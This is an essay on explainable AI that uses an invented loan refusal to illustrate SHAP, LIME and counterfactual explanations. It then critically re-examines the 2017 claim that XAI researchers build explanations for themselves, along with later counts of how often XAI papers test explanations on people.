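# The charge that explainable AI researchers built explanations for themselves

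## What AI explanations look like and who might read them

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that show people how or why an AI system produced its output. The aim predates the name, and Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace it back to MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s with a significant explanation component. Most XAI today deals with models that learn from data, and researchers have developed many techniques for explaining them. In 2017, Tim Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg complained that most XAI researchers build explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. Judging that complaint requires knowing roughly what the explanations look like and who might want one. Most of this can be shown with an invented case in which a lender runs a loan application through a model and the model outputs a refusal.

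### Opaque models

A model is opaque when people cannot work out, by looking at the model itself, why a given input led to a given output. The usual reason is size. ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations on each picture, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). Its engineers can read every parameter, and Gilpin and colleagues point out that printing them all would make a complete explanation, but no reader could use it. Models for loan data are usually much smaller, but the popular ones combine large numbers of decision trees and are still too complicated to follow by eye.

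A small model doesn't have this problem. If the lender used a five-line scorecard, the scorecard would be its own best explanation, a point that Lundberg and Lee (2017) make about simple models in general in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. For complex models, they use a second, simpler model that approximates the first. This produces a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training for a model that people can't read directly. (Mechanistic interpretability, a different line of research, explains a neural network by studying its internal components and activity.) Because the procedure is separate, the explanation can misdescribe the model. Martens and colleagues give the example of an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the credit model never uses it. Researchers use the term faithfulness for how accurately an explanation reflects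 what the model computes.

Many systems need no explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of sorting post by postal code, where people trust the system because they have tested it thoroughly. They argue that explanations are needed when nobody can fully specify what the system should do. For instance, a lender may want a fair model but have no complete definition of fairness to test it against, so somebody has to judge the model's reasons.

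### Feature attribution

A feature is one of the model's inputs, such as income. A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it pushed the output up or down. SHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, is one of the most common. For the refused loan, a developer using SHAP might see this:

| | Applicant's value | Push on the output (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | +0.4 |
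| Income | £26,000 | −0.9 |
| Job tenure | 7 months | −0.3 |
| Account age | 9 years | +0.2 |
| **Total** | | **−0.6** |

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal, so zero means a 50% chance of approval, a positive number means a higher chance and a negative number means a lower one. A total of −0.6 converts to 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about a 35% chance. This lender approves at 50% and above, so it refuses the application. Developers commonly see this unit. According to the documentation for SHAP's *waterfall plot*, which charts such a table as a series of steps from the baseline to the total, log-odds are the default for classifiers built with XGBoost, a widely used package for combining decision trees.

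The baseline is the model's average output over a background set of applicants. Starting from this baseline, SHAP adds the facts about this applicant one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. The size of each change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders (six for three features). Suppose a low income counts more heavily against people who have just started a job. Adding income might then lower the output by 0.8 in the three orders where it comes before job tenure, and by 1.0 in the three where it comes after. The table shows the average, −0.9.

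LIME, another common method, gets its scores by making many slightly altered copies of the application, running them through the model, and fitting a simple linear formula to the results. The two methods may disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

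For images, a feature attribution is usually a saliency map, which shows the image with the pixels or regions that mattered most highlighted in colour. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) includes one for a traffic-monitoring system, in which red patches mark the parts of a street scene that did most to make the model classify it as congested. One way to produce a saliency map is to cover part of the image, run the model again, measure how much the output changes, and repeat this across the whole image.

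### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For the same refusal it might read: "Your income was £26,000. If it had been £33,000, with everything else the same, you would have got the loan." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this format for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, with a refused loan as their first example. A program can produce one without looking inside the model, by altering the inputs, rerunning the model, and keeping the smallest change that reverses the decision. The attribution table doesn't show how the output would respond to a different income, so a reader couldn't get the £33,000 from it.

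To find the "smallest" change, however, someone has to decide how to compare different kinds of change, such as an extra £7,000 a year and an extra two years in the job. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure of distance open and suggest that several different counterfactuals will often help more than the single closest one. The freedom to choose among counterfactuals can also be abused. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender who tells a woman that she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but does not tell her that the model would have approved her if she were a man.

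Explanations of this kind now have some legal backing in Europe. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a ruling about a mobile phone operator in Austria that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation he could understand and use to challenge the decision. It added that merely handing over an algorithm would not be enough, but that telling him how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate.

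### Four readers of one refusal

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) examines several uses of machine learning, including a loan application, and identifies six roles people can have in relation to the system. If we merge the two roles held by the lender's staff and leave out the past customers whose data trained the system, four kinds of reader remain.

Developers build, train or test the model, and include data scientists and machine learning engineers. According to Preece and colleagues, they seek explanations mainly for testing and debugging. Faced with the refused loan, a developer would ask whether the model is working properly. The −0.9 for income might reflect a real pattern in the repayment records, or somebody might have entered a monthly salary in a column meant for yearly ones.

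The end user is the person who acts on the model's output, in this case the loan officer. She has to decide whether to go along with the refusal. The customer's seven months in the present job may, for example, follow ten years in the same trade, which isn't among the model's inputs. If she accepts the refusal, she also has to justify it to the customer.

The affected person is the applicant. Wachter and colleagues say an explanation could help someone in this position understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a different result next time. Some people want to know other things. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 people without technical training question a researcher about one of two systems, an algorithm that predicts employment or a health wristband for elderly care. Participants who saw high risks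 in the system asked about the intentions behind its use, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. An applicant who wants to know why the bank uses a model for such decisions will not find the answer in the table or the counterfactual.

Lastly, an auditor checks a model they didn't build against a standard, and may work in the bank's own risk department or for a regulator. The auditor wants to know whether the model treats applicants as the law and the bank's rules require, and a single refusal is weak evidence for that. An auditor would rather compare thousands of attributions, or change one input slightly at a time to see whether the output jumps. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed people about how explanations are used in practice. They report that financial institutions want to run this second check, since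 a large jump can indicate an unstable model. Auditors also have reason to distrust the explanations themselves. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a developer trains a model that discriminates on real cases while its LIME and SHAP attributions look harmless.

Researchers do not use these names consistently. Preece and colleagues count an insurer's clients among the "users" of its AI tool, and Bhatt and colleagues use "end users" for both the people who act on a model's output and the people the model affects. A finding about "users" can therefore be about the loan officer, the applicant or both.

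### What takes training to read

Parts of the attribution table are easy to understand. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed a SHAP attribution for a credit card application to nine people with no formal training in machine learning. All nine could tell which features had mattered most and whether each had counted for or against the applicant. Similar readers would presumably see at once that income hurt the loan application most.

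They would have more trouble telling how much the £26,000 hurt the applicant's chances, because the effect of a −0.9 push depends on the applicant's starting score. From the baseline of +0.4, it lowers the chance of approval from 60% to 38%. For an applicant at +3.0, it would lower the chance from 95% to 89%. The −0.9 also depends on which background applicants the developer chose for comparison. Against a richer group, the same £26,000 would probably get a more negative number.

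The sign of an attribution can also mislead. A minus beside job tenure means that seven months counted against this applicant. The minus alone doesn't establish that a somewhat longer tenure would count less against them, though four of the nine participants made an inference of this kind from the SHAP attribution. Such inferences are often right, but an example in the SHAP documentation shows how they can fail. In a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, a capital gain of $2,174 pushes the prediction sharply down, and low gains in general are a worse sign than no gain at all. Someone with no gain who made a small one to improve their score would therefore lower it.

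Correlated features raise a harder problem that the table doesn't show. Sarpong and Commey give age, tenure and account balance as a typical cluster in credit scoring. To score job tenure, SHAP uses a stand-in for "tenure unknown". The developer can draw the stand-in values from all background applicants, or only from those who resemble this applicant in other respects. When features are correlated, the two methods give different numbers and sometimes contradictory explanations. Readers who don't know about this choice can't ask which method the developer used.

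Professional training in another field does not seem to be enough to understand AI explanations. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed a small group of legal experts several explanations of a credit decision, including SHAP, and found that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. Readers with technical training can also misread explanations. According to Sarpong and Commey, applied researchers have claimed in published papers that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, which no standard method supports without strong further assumptions.

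Counterfactuals are easier to read, though people misread them too. All nine of Xuan and colleagues' participants understood that the listed changes had to happen together. Seven also thought the features in the counterfactual were the most important to the original decision. That doesn't follow, because a feature may appear there only because a small change to it is enough to change the decision.

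### Testing with people and without

A proxy evaluation scores an explanation by computation, without involving people. For the loan, a researcher might replace the applicant's income with a typical one, rerun the model, check whether the output rises about as much as the attribution implies, and repeat this for thousands of applications. Another proxy is the number of features in the explanation, on the assumption that shorter explanations are clearer. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such tests when experiments with people have already validated that type of model, when a method is still immature, or when experiments on people would be unethical.

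In a human-subject study, people other than the authors use or judge the explanation, and the researchers record their responses. Doshi-Velez and Kim separate simplified tasks, which lay people can do, from real tasks done by experts. A simplified task might show volunteers a loan application and an attribution and ask them to predict the model's output. Xuan and colleagues used lay participants to test whether a chatbot could correct misreadings of explanations, with 316 people taking part online. A more demanding study would give loan officers actual files and count how many of the model's mistakes they catch. The benchmark would be how many they catch with an explanation written by a colleague.

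Neither kind of test can replace the other. People cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful. Gilpin and colleagues repeat a warning that human judges favour simple descriptions, so researchers who rely on them may build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. A proxy can in principle measure faithfulness, but a perfectly faithful table of log-odds may still baffle the applicant. Proxies can also mismeasure faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that when researchers blank out or swap inputs, the model may do badly only because the altered cases don't resemble its training data, and the attribution then scores better than it should.

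Who takes part in a study also matters. If a researcher tested the loan table on graduate students in machine learning and they read it correctly, the test would count as a human-subject study. It would be decent evidence that developers can read the table, but very weak evidence that the applicant can.

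## The 2017 argument and its count of 23 papers

The complaint that explainable AI researchers build explanations for themselves began as a complaint about ordinary software. Alan Cooper's *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* (2004), first published in 1999, argues that computers are hard to use because the industry leaves design decisions to programmers. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) applied this argument to explanations and supported it with a count of papers.

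### Cooper on programmers

Cooper had been a programmer himself and created the tool that Microsoft turned into Visual Basic. He recalls telling a conference of more than 2,500 engineers in 1999 that the inmates were running the asylum and that they were the inmates. An hour later they gave him a standing ovation.

IEEE Micro's *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum* (2000), a review of the first edition of Cooper's book, explains his reasoning. Programming is hard, so programmers simplify the job wherever they can. An interface that mirrors the program's inner workings is easier to build than one that mirrors the user's view of the task, so programmers choose the first. They understand the result and don't see why it frustrates other people. Planning documents don't correct the mistake because they rarely describe the users clearly. Programmers try to put themselves in the users' place but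 end up imagining users who think like programmers. A blog post about the book, *The Inmates are Running the Asylum* (2013), quotes Cooper's summary that programmers work hard to make software easy, but "their frame of reference is themselves".

None of this requires bad intentions. In the 2004 foreword, Cooper apologises to any programmer who felt accused, and blames a process that gives them too little time, conflicting orders and not enough guidance. He wants interaction designers, who specialise in how a product behaves towards its user, to settle the design before anyone writes code. In the summary of a conference talk in *The Inmates are Running the Asylum*, Cooper (1999) likened the existing arrangement to building contractors telling architects where to put the windows.

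He also thought a product could have every feature on its specification and still be the wrong product. His book describes a classroom test in which the teacher lists a product's features, which are an engine, four wheels with rubber tyres, a transmission, a metal chassis and a steering wheel. By then every student has written down "automobile", but the teacher adds that the product cuts grass and is comfortable to sit on. Likewise, an explanation can be short and faithful and still answer a question the reader didn't ask.

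Cooper's evidence is mostly stories from the industry and from his own consulting work, and it concerns commercial products. He traces the habit of designing software while building it to universities. He accepts it there as part of research, but objects to businesses copying it. Most of what Miller, Howe and Sonenberg later criticised was research.

### From software to explanations

Miller and Sonenberg are computer scientists and Howe is a psychologist, all then at the University of Melbourne. They wrote their paper for a workshop on XAI at IJCAI 2017, an international AI conference, so they were addressing the researchers they criticized. They included themselves in the criticism, writing that "most of us as AI researchers" build for ourselves. They admit that the title is tongue-in-cheek but insist that the parallel with Cooper is real. In their view, the experts who best understand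 a complex model should not be left to decide what counts as a good explanation of it, because they will often get it wrong.

The SHAP table for the refused loan, with its log-odds, fits Cooper's pattern rather well. But SHAP is a research method, and it doesn't have customers in the way a word processor does. One could reply that a method for producing explanations needs a recipient more than most methods do. Miller and colleagues open their paper with a passage from the psychologist Denis Hilton, who held that explaining always involves someone explaining something to someone.

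Unlike Cooper, who wanted to take design away from programmers, they would leave it with AI researchers but have them build on existing research into how people explain things to each other, and test the results on people. According to this research, people ask why one thing happened rather than another, expect one or two causes instead of the full list, and care more about whether an explanation is simple, relevant and consistent with what they know than about how probable it is. They also treat explaining as a conversation, in which the speaker should give only as much as the listener needs.

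The accusation contains three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- XAI researchers do not draw on the philosophy, psychology and cognitive science of explanation.
- They do not test their explanations on people.
- They therefore build explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose a bank's team has never opened a psychology journal, but watches forty applicants struggle with drafts of a refusal letter and rewrites it until they understand it. That team has served its audience well without using any psychology research. Another team might derive an algorithm from Hilton's work, test it on graduate students in machine learning, and end up with something only such students can use. So the "therefore" in the claim about audience needs more support than the two claims before it provide.

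### How they scored the papers

The organisers of the IJCAI workshop had posted a reading list on its website and asked people to send in related papers. Miller and colleagues used the list as it stood on 16 May 2017, when it had 23 entries. They saw two advantages in it: the XAI community had compiled it, so it reflected what at least some of that community thought relevant, and Miller and colleagues had contributed nothing to it, so they couldn't have picked papers to suit their argument.

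They excluded one entry, a review by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo of research on how people explain things, because it was not about AI. That was reasonable, but the entry is slight evidence against their argument, because somebody else thought a psychology review belonged on an XAI reading list. They judged five of the other 22 papers to be off topic, which left 17.

Each paper got a score from 0 to 2 for its use of social science, which Miller and colleagues call "data driven". A paper scored 1 if its references included at least one suitable article on explanation. To be suitable, an article had to meet three conditions:

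- Human explanation, or the way people attribute causes, was one of its main topics.
- It supported its claims with data from experiments on human behaviour.
- It appeared outside computer science, or contributed to the understanding of explanation beyond AI.

To score 2, a paper also had to describe an algorithm, derived from such research, for generating explanations. All other papers scored 0.

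On "validation", the score for human data, a paper got 1 if its evaluation used data from human behavioural studies and 0 if it didn't. Reviews and position papers got "not applicable", since they presented no algorithm or model to evaluate.

Under these rules, a single passing citation is enough for a 1, so the score can exaggerate how much a paper relies on psychology. The condition about experiments also excludes most philosophy, since philosophers seldom run them. An XAI paper could be based entirely on philosophical work about explanation and still score 0. The abstract lists philosophy first among the fields that XAI should draw on, but the count doesn't measure whether researchers had ignored it.

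### What the scores add up to

Of the 17 on-topic papers, 11 scored 0 for social science, four scored 1 and one scored 2. The remaining paper's score was unclear because it cited a cognitive science article that Miller and colleagues could not find. The human data criterion did not apply to three papers. Of the other 14, four used human data and ten did not.

Miller and colleagues report the two measures separately. Their appendix gives the scores for every paper, however, so it is possible to cross them:

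| Use of social science | Human data | No human data | Not applicable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 1 or 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Scored 0 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **10** | **3** | **17** |

No on-topic paper both had human data and cited a suitable article on how people explain. The four with human data were about generating explanations of images, helping people debug a learning system, explaining the predictions of classifiers, and explaining the behaviour of simulated soldiers. The only paper on the list that met both conditions was a 2015 article in *Science* about learning new concepts from few examples, which Miller and colleagues had classed as off topic.

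The numbers are too small to show that XAI had split into people who read psychology and people who ran experiments. Only three of the 14 testable papers had a suitable citation, and none of those three was among the four tested papers. If the three had been picked at random from the 14, the two groups would still have had no overlap about one time in three.

The only 2 given to an on-topic paper looks like a mistake. It went to a 2005 article on explanation in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting old ones. The appendix calls the article a survey and marks it "not applicable" for human data, a label supposedly given to three papers because they had no algorithm to evaluate. That contradicts the score, since a 2 is for papers that describe an algorithm derived from social science. If the score should have been 1, then no on-topic paper had an algorithm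 based on research into human explanation, and the result would be more favourable to Miller and colleagues than the one they published.

Their summary of the results also has errors. They write that "only four articles referenced relevant social science research" and that one of these built a model on it, but their table has five, four that scored 1 and one that scored 2. If the article they couldn't find was also suitable, the total would be six. They also write that researchers were not undertaking serious experiments on human behaviour, although four of the 14 testable papers received the mark for human data. Perhaps they thought those experiments weren't serious, but the scoring doesn't record quality. A few lines later they call such experiments "rare", which is easier to defend.

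The five papers that cited suitable work came from three groups of researchers. Two are on robot and task planning and share four authors. Two are on case-based reasoning and share two authors. The fifth is Doshi-Velez and Kim's position paper on how to evaluate explanations. The small number of groups is a further sign that the habit of citing such work had not spread far.

The accusation concerned current research, but four of the 17 papers date from 2008 or earlier, one of them from 1991. Excluding those four lowers both proportions only slightly, to 3 of 13 papers with a suitable citation and 3 of 11 that used human data.

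Sample size is a bigger problem. Even in a random sample of XAI papers, finding human data in 4 out of 14 would be compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 58%. The list was not random, because people chose what to send in. Miller and colleagues don't report who did the scoring or whether a second person checked it. The count is decent evidence that neither practice was standard among papers that this workshop's community thought worth reading, but it gives only a rough idea of how common either was in the field. Other researchers have since made much larger counts.

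### What the authors conceded

Miller and colleagues call their survey "merely illustrative" and say they never meant it to be close to comprehensive. They do maintain that the pattern holds more widely, but they base this on their own reading of the literature, which nobody else can check.

They also deny that every XAI paper needs an experiment on people. They accept proxy studies as valid, especially for early-stage methods, and grant that computational problems are interesting in their own right. Some of the ten papers that scored zero for human data may therefore have been at a stage where a computed score was good enough, and the count doesn't separate them from papers that should have included human participants but didn't.

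The 2016 paper by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that introduced LIME scored 0 on social science, yet Miller and colleagues call the work remarkable. They explain that Ribeiro and his co-authors used a series of experiments to develop their own understanding of how people evaluate explanations. They argue that not every researcher can do that, and that those who can't would do well to start from existing social science.

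This makes borrowing and testing partly interchangeable. If a researcher can learn what people need from either psychologists or experiments, the papers to worry about are those that used neither. The appendix shows six such papers among the 17. Nine used at least one, and the other two are hard to classify because one had nothing to test and the other contained the citation that nobody could trace. On this reading, roughly a third of the papers clearly failed, far fewer than one might assume from the 11 zeros on one measure and ten on the other. That figure probably understates the problem, because a single citation to a psychologist is a poor substitute for an experiment.

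### Why neither score measures the audience

The appendix has columns for topic, social science, human data and comments, but none for each paper's intended reader. A paper whose explanations happened to suit loan applicants very well would get two zeros if it cited no psychologist and included no experiment.

Judging by their titles, the papers were meant for different readers. One presents an interpretable model for predicting strokes, presumably for doctors, and it scored 0 for human data. Two others, on opening the black box of deep neural networks and on understanding networks that learn by trial and error, scored 0 on both measures. Both are about how neural networks work, so their natural readers are other researchers. They could be called explanations that researchers built for researchers, but it's hard to see which end users were let down. The scores have no bearing on whether researchers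 are a proper audience for XAI, which is a separate dispute.

Miller and colleagues offer the count only as support for the hypothesis that social science and experiments on people have too little impact on XAI. The claim that researchers build for themselves appears in the abstract and relies on Cooper's argument. People who consult neither the science nor the users have to rely on their own intuitions, which will tend to suit people like them.

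That is plausible, but it is an inference. It would be wrong if AI researchers had fairly good intuitions about what a nurse or a loan officer needs, or if the intended users were often other AI researchers. Checking it directly would require recording whom each explanation was for, who took part in any test of it, and who later used it. The 2017 paper never defines "the intended users", which is a notable gap because its argument started with Cooper, who wanted designers to describe a specific user in detail before anyone built anything.

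### Miller's later versions

Miller filled that gap with a much longer work, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from social science venues. He posted a first version in 2017, and a journal published the survey in 2019. The survey repeats that most XAI work seems to rely on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and it cites the 2017 count, noting that the sample was small. It also argues that the experts who understand the models best are badly placed to judge how useful an explanation is to "lay users".

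Those two words change the accusation, because if the intended users are lay people, an explanation that only a developer can read has missed its audience. Yet on the same page Miller lists debugging machine learning models among the applications of explanation, and the people who do that are often developers. Miller's summary of the count in the survey also omits the earlier complaint about the shortage of experiments, and mentions only that XAI papers fail to cite or build on social science.

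Most of the survey is about what AI researchers could learn. Miller picks out four findings that he believed most of them didn't know. Three were in the 2017 paper in similar form: explanations are contrastive, selective and social. He words the fourth more provocatively than before, as "probabilities probably don't matter". He means that people find a cause more satisfying than a statistic, and that the most likely explanation isn't always the best one for them. He doesn't mean that truth is unimportant.

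Miller's *Explainable AI*, slides for a July 2021 talk, illustrates this with a patient who has gained weight and feels tired and sick. The doctor thinks there is an 80% chance that the patient has stopped exercising, which would explain the weight gain. Glandular fever (50%) would explain the tiredness, and a stomach virus (50%) the nausea. Pregnancy (15%) would explain all three symptoms. If the three separate causes are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, which is higher than the chance of pregnancy. Experiments by Lombrozo, which Miller and colleagues cite, found that people disproportionately favour simpler explanations over likelier ones, so many would presumably choose pregnancy. An XAI method that always reported the most probable set of causes would give these people an answer they find unconvincing. Whether the method should accommodate their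 preference is a separate question, since the preference may lead them to the wrong diagnosis.

Miller made the accusation more strongly in some talks than in others. According to the programme of an Australian workshop, OZCHI's *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), he would demonstrate that most work in XAI is "ignorant of the social sciences". By April 2021 he had softened the accusation. In the abstract of a talk at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Miller's *Explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), he warned only that XAI "risks a similar fate" to badly designed software. In an abstract for the University of Queensland, he said the risk arises if researchers and practitioners fail to work across disciplines. In the July 2021 slides, he addresses AI researchers as "fellow inmates" and tells them that validation on human data is necessary "at some point!". He also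 asks the "wardens", apparently social scientists and interaction designers, to help.

A more substantial change came later, when Miller (2023) argued in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that explaining a machine's recommendation does little to improve people's decisions. He cited a series of experiments that supported this claim and acknowledged some that contradicted it. In a study by his own group, an AI assistant recommended moves, with explanations, to expert board game players. Many players didn't really engage with the recommendations or the explanations, and the group found no statistically significant improvement in their decisions.

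Miller describes two imaginary friends. Bluster tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people to choose, three preferred Bluster. He argues that most explainable AI behaves like Bluster, including contrastive explanation, which still defends the machine's answer against the alternatives. He proposes tools that behave like Prudence. His slides for a seminar the following January, *Explainable AI is Dead! Long Live Explainable AI!* (2024), show a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. The doctor chooses a hypothesis, such as melanoma, and sees which of the patient's signs count for and against it.

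In 2017, Miller and his co-authors called contrastive explanation perhaps the most important result for XAI to adopt. Six years later, he thought a method could use it and still leave the decision-maker no better off. If he is right, researchers could cite the relevant psychology and still fail the people they meant to help. Even if they also ran experiments, they could learn only that the explanation didn't work.

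### The slogan in other hands

Other writers have tended to repeat the accusation without the qualifications. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) reports a view that machine learning researchers, most of them expert users of AI, had dominated the first wave of XAI. It then quotes Miller saying that the inmates are running the asylum, without calling this a risk or giving the count of papers. The article also describes research in which AI professionals misread the tools meant to help them, which counts against the slogan's implication that the explanations at least work for the people who build models.

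*Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (2023), a review, paraphrases Cooper's thesis and then repeats, almost word for word, Miller's sentence that most XAI work relied on researchers' intuition alone. Miller had written that this was "fair to say", but the review states it as fact and gives no citation for the sentence. The count was six years old by then, and XAI had presumably grown a great deal, so the claim needed new evidence.

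*Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) mentions the criticism that XAI systems seem to be made only for experts, and agrees that this makes it harder for novices to find faults. But it concludes from its own surveys that developers are a viable target group for XAI, and so partly recommends what the criticism objects to.

Martens and colleagues use the slogan in the introduction to their warning about AI explanations. They write that researchers' interests arguably drive XAI research more than the needs of applications do, and they call "inmates running the asylum" an apt description. This accusation differs from the original because it is about what researchers want to work on. Cooper thought programmers meant well but lacked guidance, and Miller thought researchers relied on the wrong intuitions. A count of citations and experiments can't establish what researchers want, because a researcher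 who cares only about users may still not have read any psychology.

The reading list for the original count included a 2014 paper by two of them, David Martens and Foster Provost, on explaining how a program classifies documents. The paper scored 0 for both social science and human data.

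## Counts of how often explanations are tested on people

Miller and colleagues found human data in four of 14 papers. Several groups have since checked much larger sets of papers for tests of explanations on people. The lowest result is 0.7% of 18,254 papers, while another group found 22% of 312. Most of the difference comes from how each group searched and which papers it read.

### The 0.7% figure

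Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) made the largest count, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They spent three months searching Scopus, a large database of academic papers, with a librarian and found 18,254 papers and preprints about XAI. They left out reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English. A second, narrower search kept only papers whose titles or abstracts contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". That left 253 papers. Three people with backgrounds in XAI scored each one by the 2017 rule for human data and rejected 16 as off topic. Of the other 237, 128 had a human evaluation, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

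Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers. Their division counts the other 18,001 as containing no human-subject studies, which would be reasonable only if the second search caught nearly every paper that had one. The published search string makes that very unlikely. It requires "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user", followed closely by "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". The list omits "study", so the search misses an abstract that reports "a user study with 60 nurses". It also misses "200 participants took our survey" and, because word order matters, "we evaluated the explanations with users".

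The 0.7% is therefore a minimum. If 10% of the 18,001 unread papers had a human-subject study, that would add about 1,800 papers to the 128, for a total of 1,928 out of 18,254, or 10.6%. If 20% of them had one, the overall share would be 20.4%. The 253 papers can't be used to estimate the share among the unread ones, because Suh and colleagues selected them for mentioning people.

Suh and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%. But they give no reason to treat a factor of ten as the limit, and the number would be that high if just 6.4% of the unread papers contained human-subject studies. They also write that fewer than eight in 1,000 of the XAI papers that do not explicitly mention humans provide evidence from people, but they didn't read those papers.

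Other searches suggest that the true number is well above 128. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found 97 papers that tested explanations on people, even though it covered only nine conferences over five years. Its search terms included "user study" and "participant".

Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) screened the titles and abstracts of 8,226 papers for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and kept 1,346 as likely user studies of XAI. That number is too high, because 84 of the 274 healthcare papers they then examined had no user study. But 82 of the 274 met every criterion, and another 37 reported an evaluation with users but were rejected because of missing details or unsuitable participants. Together, that makes 119 healthcare papers that reported evaluations with users, almost as many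 as Suh and colleagues found in all fields.

Suh and colleagues' reading of the papers is more informative. Nearly half of the on-topic papers whose abstracts used phrases like "human evaluation" had not evaluated anything on people. Some had compared the method's output with labels people had written earlier. Others had trained the model on data from people, or claimed the method was explainable by design and needed no test. Suh and colleagues treat all 237 papers as making claims about human explainability, which is a little unfair, because some of these phrases have other uses. "Human feedback", for example, is also something developers use to train models, and a paper can mention it without promising to test an explanation.

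They also misreport the 2017 count. They write that none of its 23 papers included any empirical testing, but its table lists five with human data. The error doesn't affect their own figure, but it makes the older evidence look worse than it was.

### Three machine learning conferences

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, avoided the problem of unread papers by asking the same questions about every paper in their sample. They took papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine learning conferences. The text gives the years as 2023 and 2024, but the breakdown by conference lists ICLR for 2024 and 2025. They filtered the abstracts by keyword, then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers mainly about explaining models. The same model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 remaining papers.

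According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution. More than half (56%) claimed to test faithfulness, which usually doesn't require human participants, and 11% claimed to include a user study. About 4% claimed to have simulated one.

The reliability of the 11% figure depends on the language model. To check the model, Moshkovitz and colleagues drew 25 of its answers at random and answered the same questions themselves. They agreed with it on 22 of the 25 (88%). With so few answers, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. The answers were also spread over 20 questions, so probably only one or two were about user studies.

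An error rate of 12% is tolerable for the finding that 77% of papers propose new methods, but more serious for something rare. If the model got the user-study question wrong 12% of the time whatever the right answer was, it would report user studies in 12% of papers even if there were none, so the check can't rule out that many of the reported user studies don't exist. The model probably did better than average on this question, since a user study usually has its own heading and a number of participants, whereas deciding whether a paper is "primarily" about theory takes judgement. The results also stayed between 8.6% and 11.4% for each conference and year, which is some reassurance against random mistakes, though not against a mistake the model makes everywhere.

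Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about papers from two 2025 conferences in neighbouring fields. User studies appeared in 19% of the papers from CVPR, which covers computer vision, and in 20% of those from ACL, which covers language processing. The text mentions 79 relevant papers from CVPR and 108 from ACL, but the published percentages are not possible with those totals. Nearly all of them fit smaller totals of 26 papers for CVPR and 56 for ACL, which would mean that only five CVPR papers and eleven ACL papers included user studies.

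### Earlier counts

The most careful of the large counts is an older one, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022). Its reviewers searched the titles of papers from 12 major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They narrowed the 606 results to 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining a machine learning model. Of these, 22% included a user study, 58% had a quantitative evaluation, and 33% offered only examples that looked convincing. The reviewers did not read appendices, so they would have missed any user study reported only there.

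*Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021) reviewed 25 papers on explaining systems that learn by trial and error, and found no user testing in 17 of them. Most of the 25 used video games as examples.

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 117 papers on counterfactuals and found user studies in 36, or 31%. Many of those studies only tested whether counterfactuals in general were better than no explanation. Of the 100 papers that proposed a method, 25 tested it on people, and only seven compared it with a rival in a user study. The abstract gives the share of methods tested on users as 21% instead of 25%, which seems to come from dividing the 25 papers by all 117. A later paper, *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), repeats the 31% but gives the numbers as 36 out of 127, which would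 be 28%.

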